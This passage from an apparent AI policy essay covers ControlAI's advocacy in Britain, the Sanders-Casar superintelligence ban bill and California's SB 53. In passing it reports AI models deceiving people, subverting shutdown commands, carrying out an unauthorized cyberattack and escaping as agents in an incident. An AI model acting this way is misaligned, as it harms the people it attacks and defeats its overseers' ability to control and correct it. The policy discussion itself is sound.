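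ControlAI has clearly affected what British politicians talk about. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a speech on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians have joined a coalition supporting the organisation's call for binding rules. That is about twice as many as supported its deepfake proposal, so speaking openly about extinction did not scare legislators away, contrary to what some experts had expected. But the newer campaign has also run for much longer, and adding one's name is an easy way to take a position.

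In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

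In one respect, this bill fits the risk of loss of control more closely than any of the July bills, because it covers development from the start and not only products on sale. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including "subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" like the one on Hugging Face.

It is difficult to define which systems to ban. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.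 The objection is serious because researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but guaranteeing that would require narrower definitions.

Some people in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, presumably because other countries could carry on. The bill requires the government to seek such agreements but doesn't make the pause conditional on them.

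Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The American bill is also doubtful evidence that advocates can succeed without an incident. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill "addresses these recent events" and describes OpenAI's escaped agents at length. It doesn't mention ControlAI. Years of warnings may have prepared Sanders to see the incident as he did, but the announcement doesn't show whose warnings they were.

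More modest requests have done better. In September 2025, ten months before the break-in, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss of control. It has not passed. The same month, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers to report some loss-of-control incidents. Stix and colleagues trace that requirement to an earlier expert report on frontier AI policy in California. SB 53 is the clearest case so far of people arguing for a rule on loss of control, and a legislature passing one, before any major incident. It does not forbid companies to build the systems involved.
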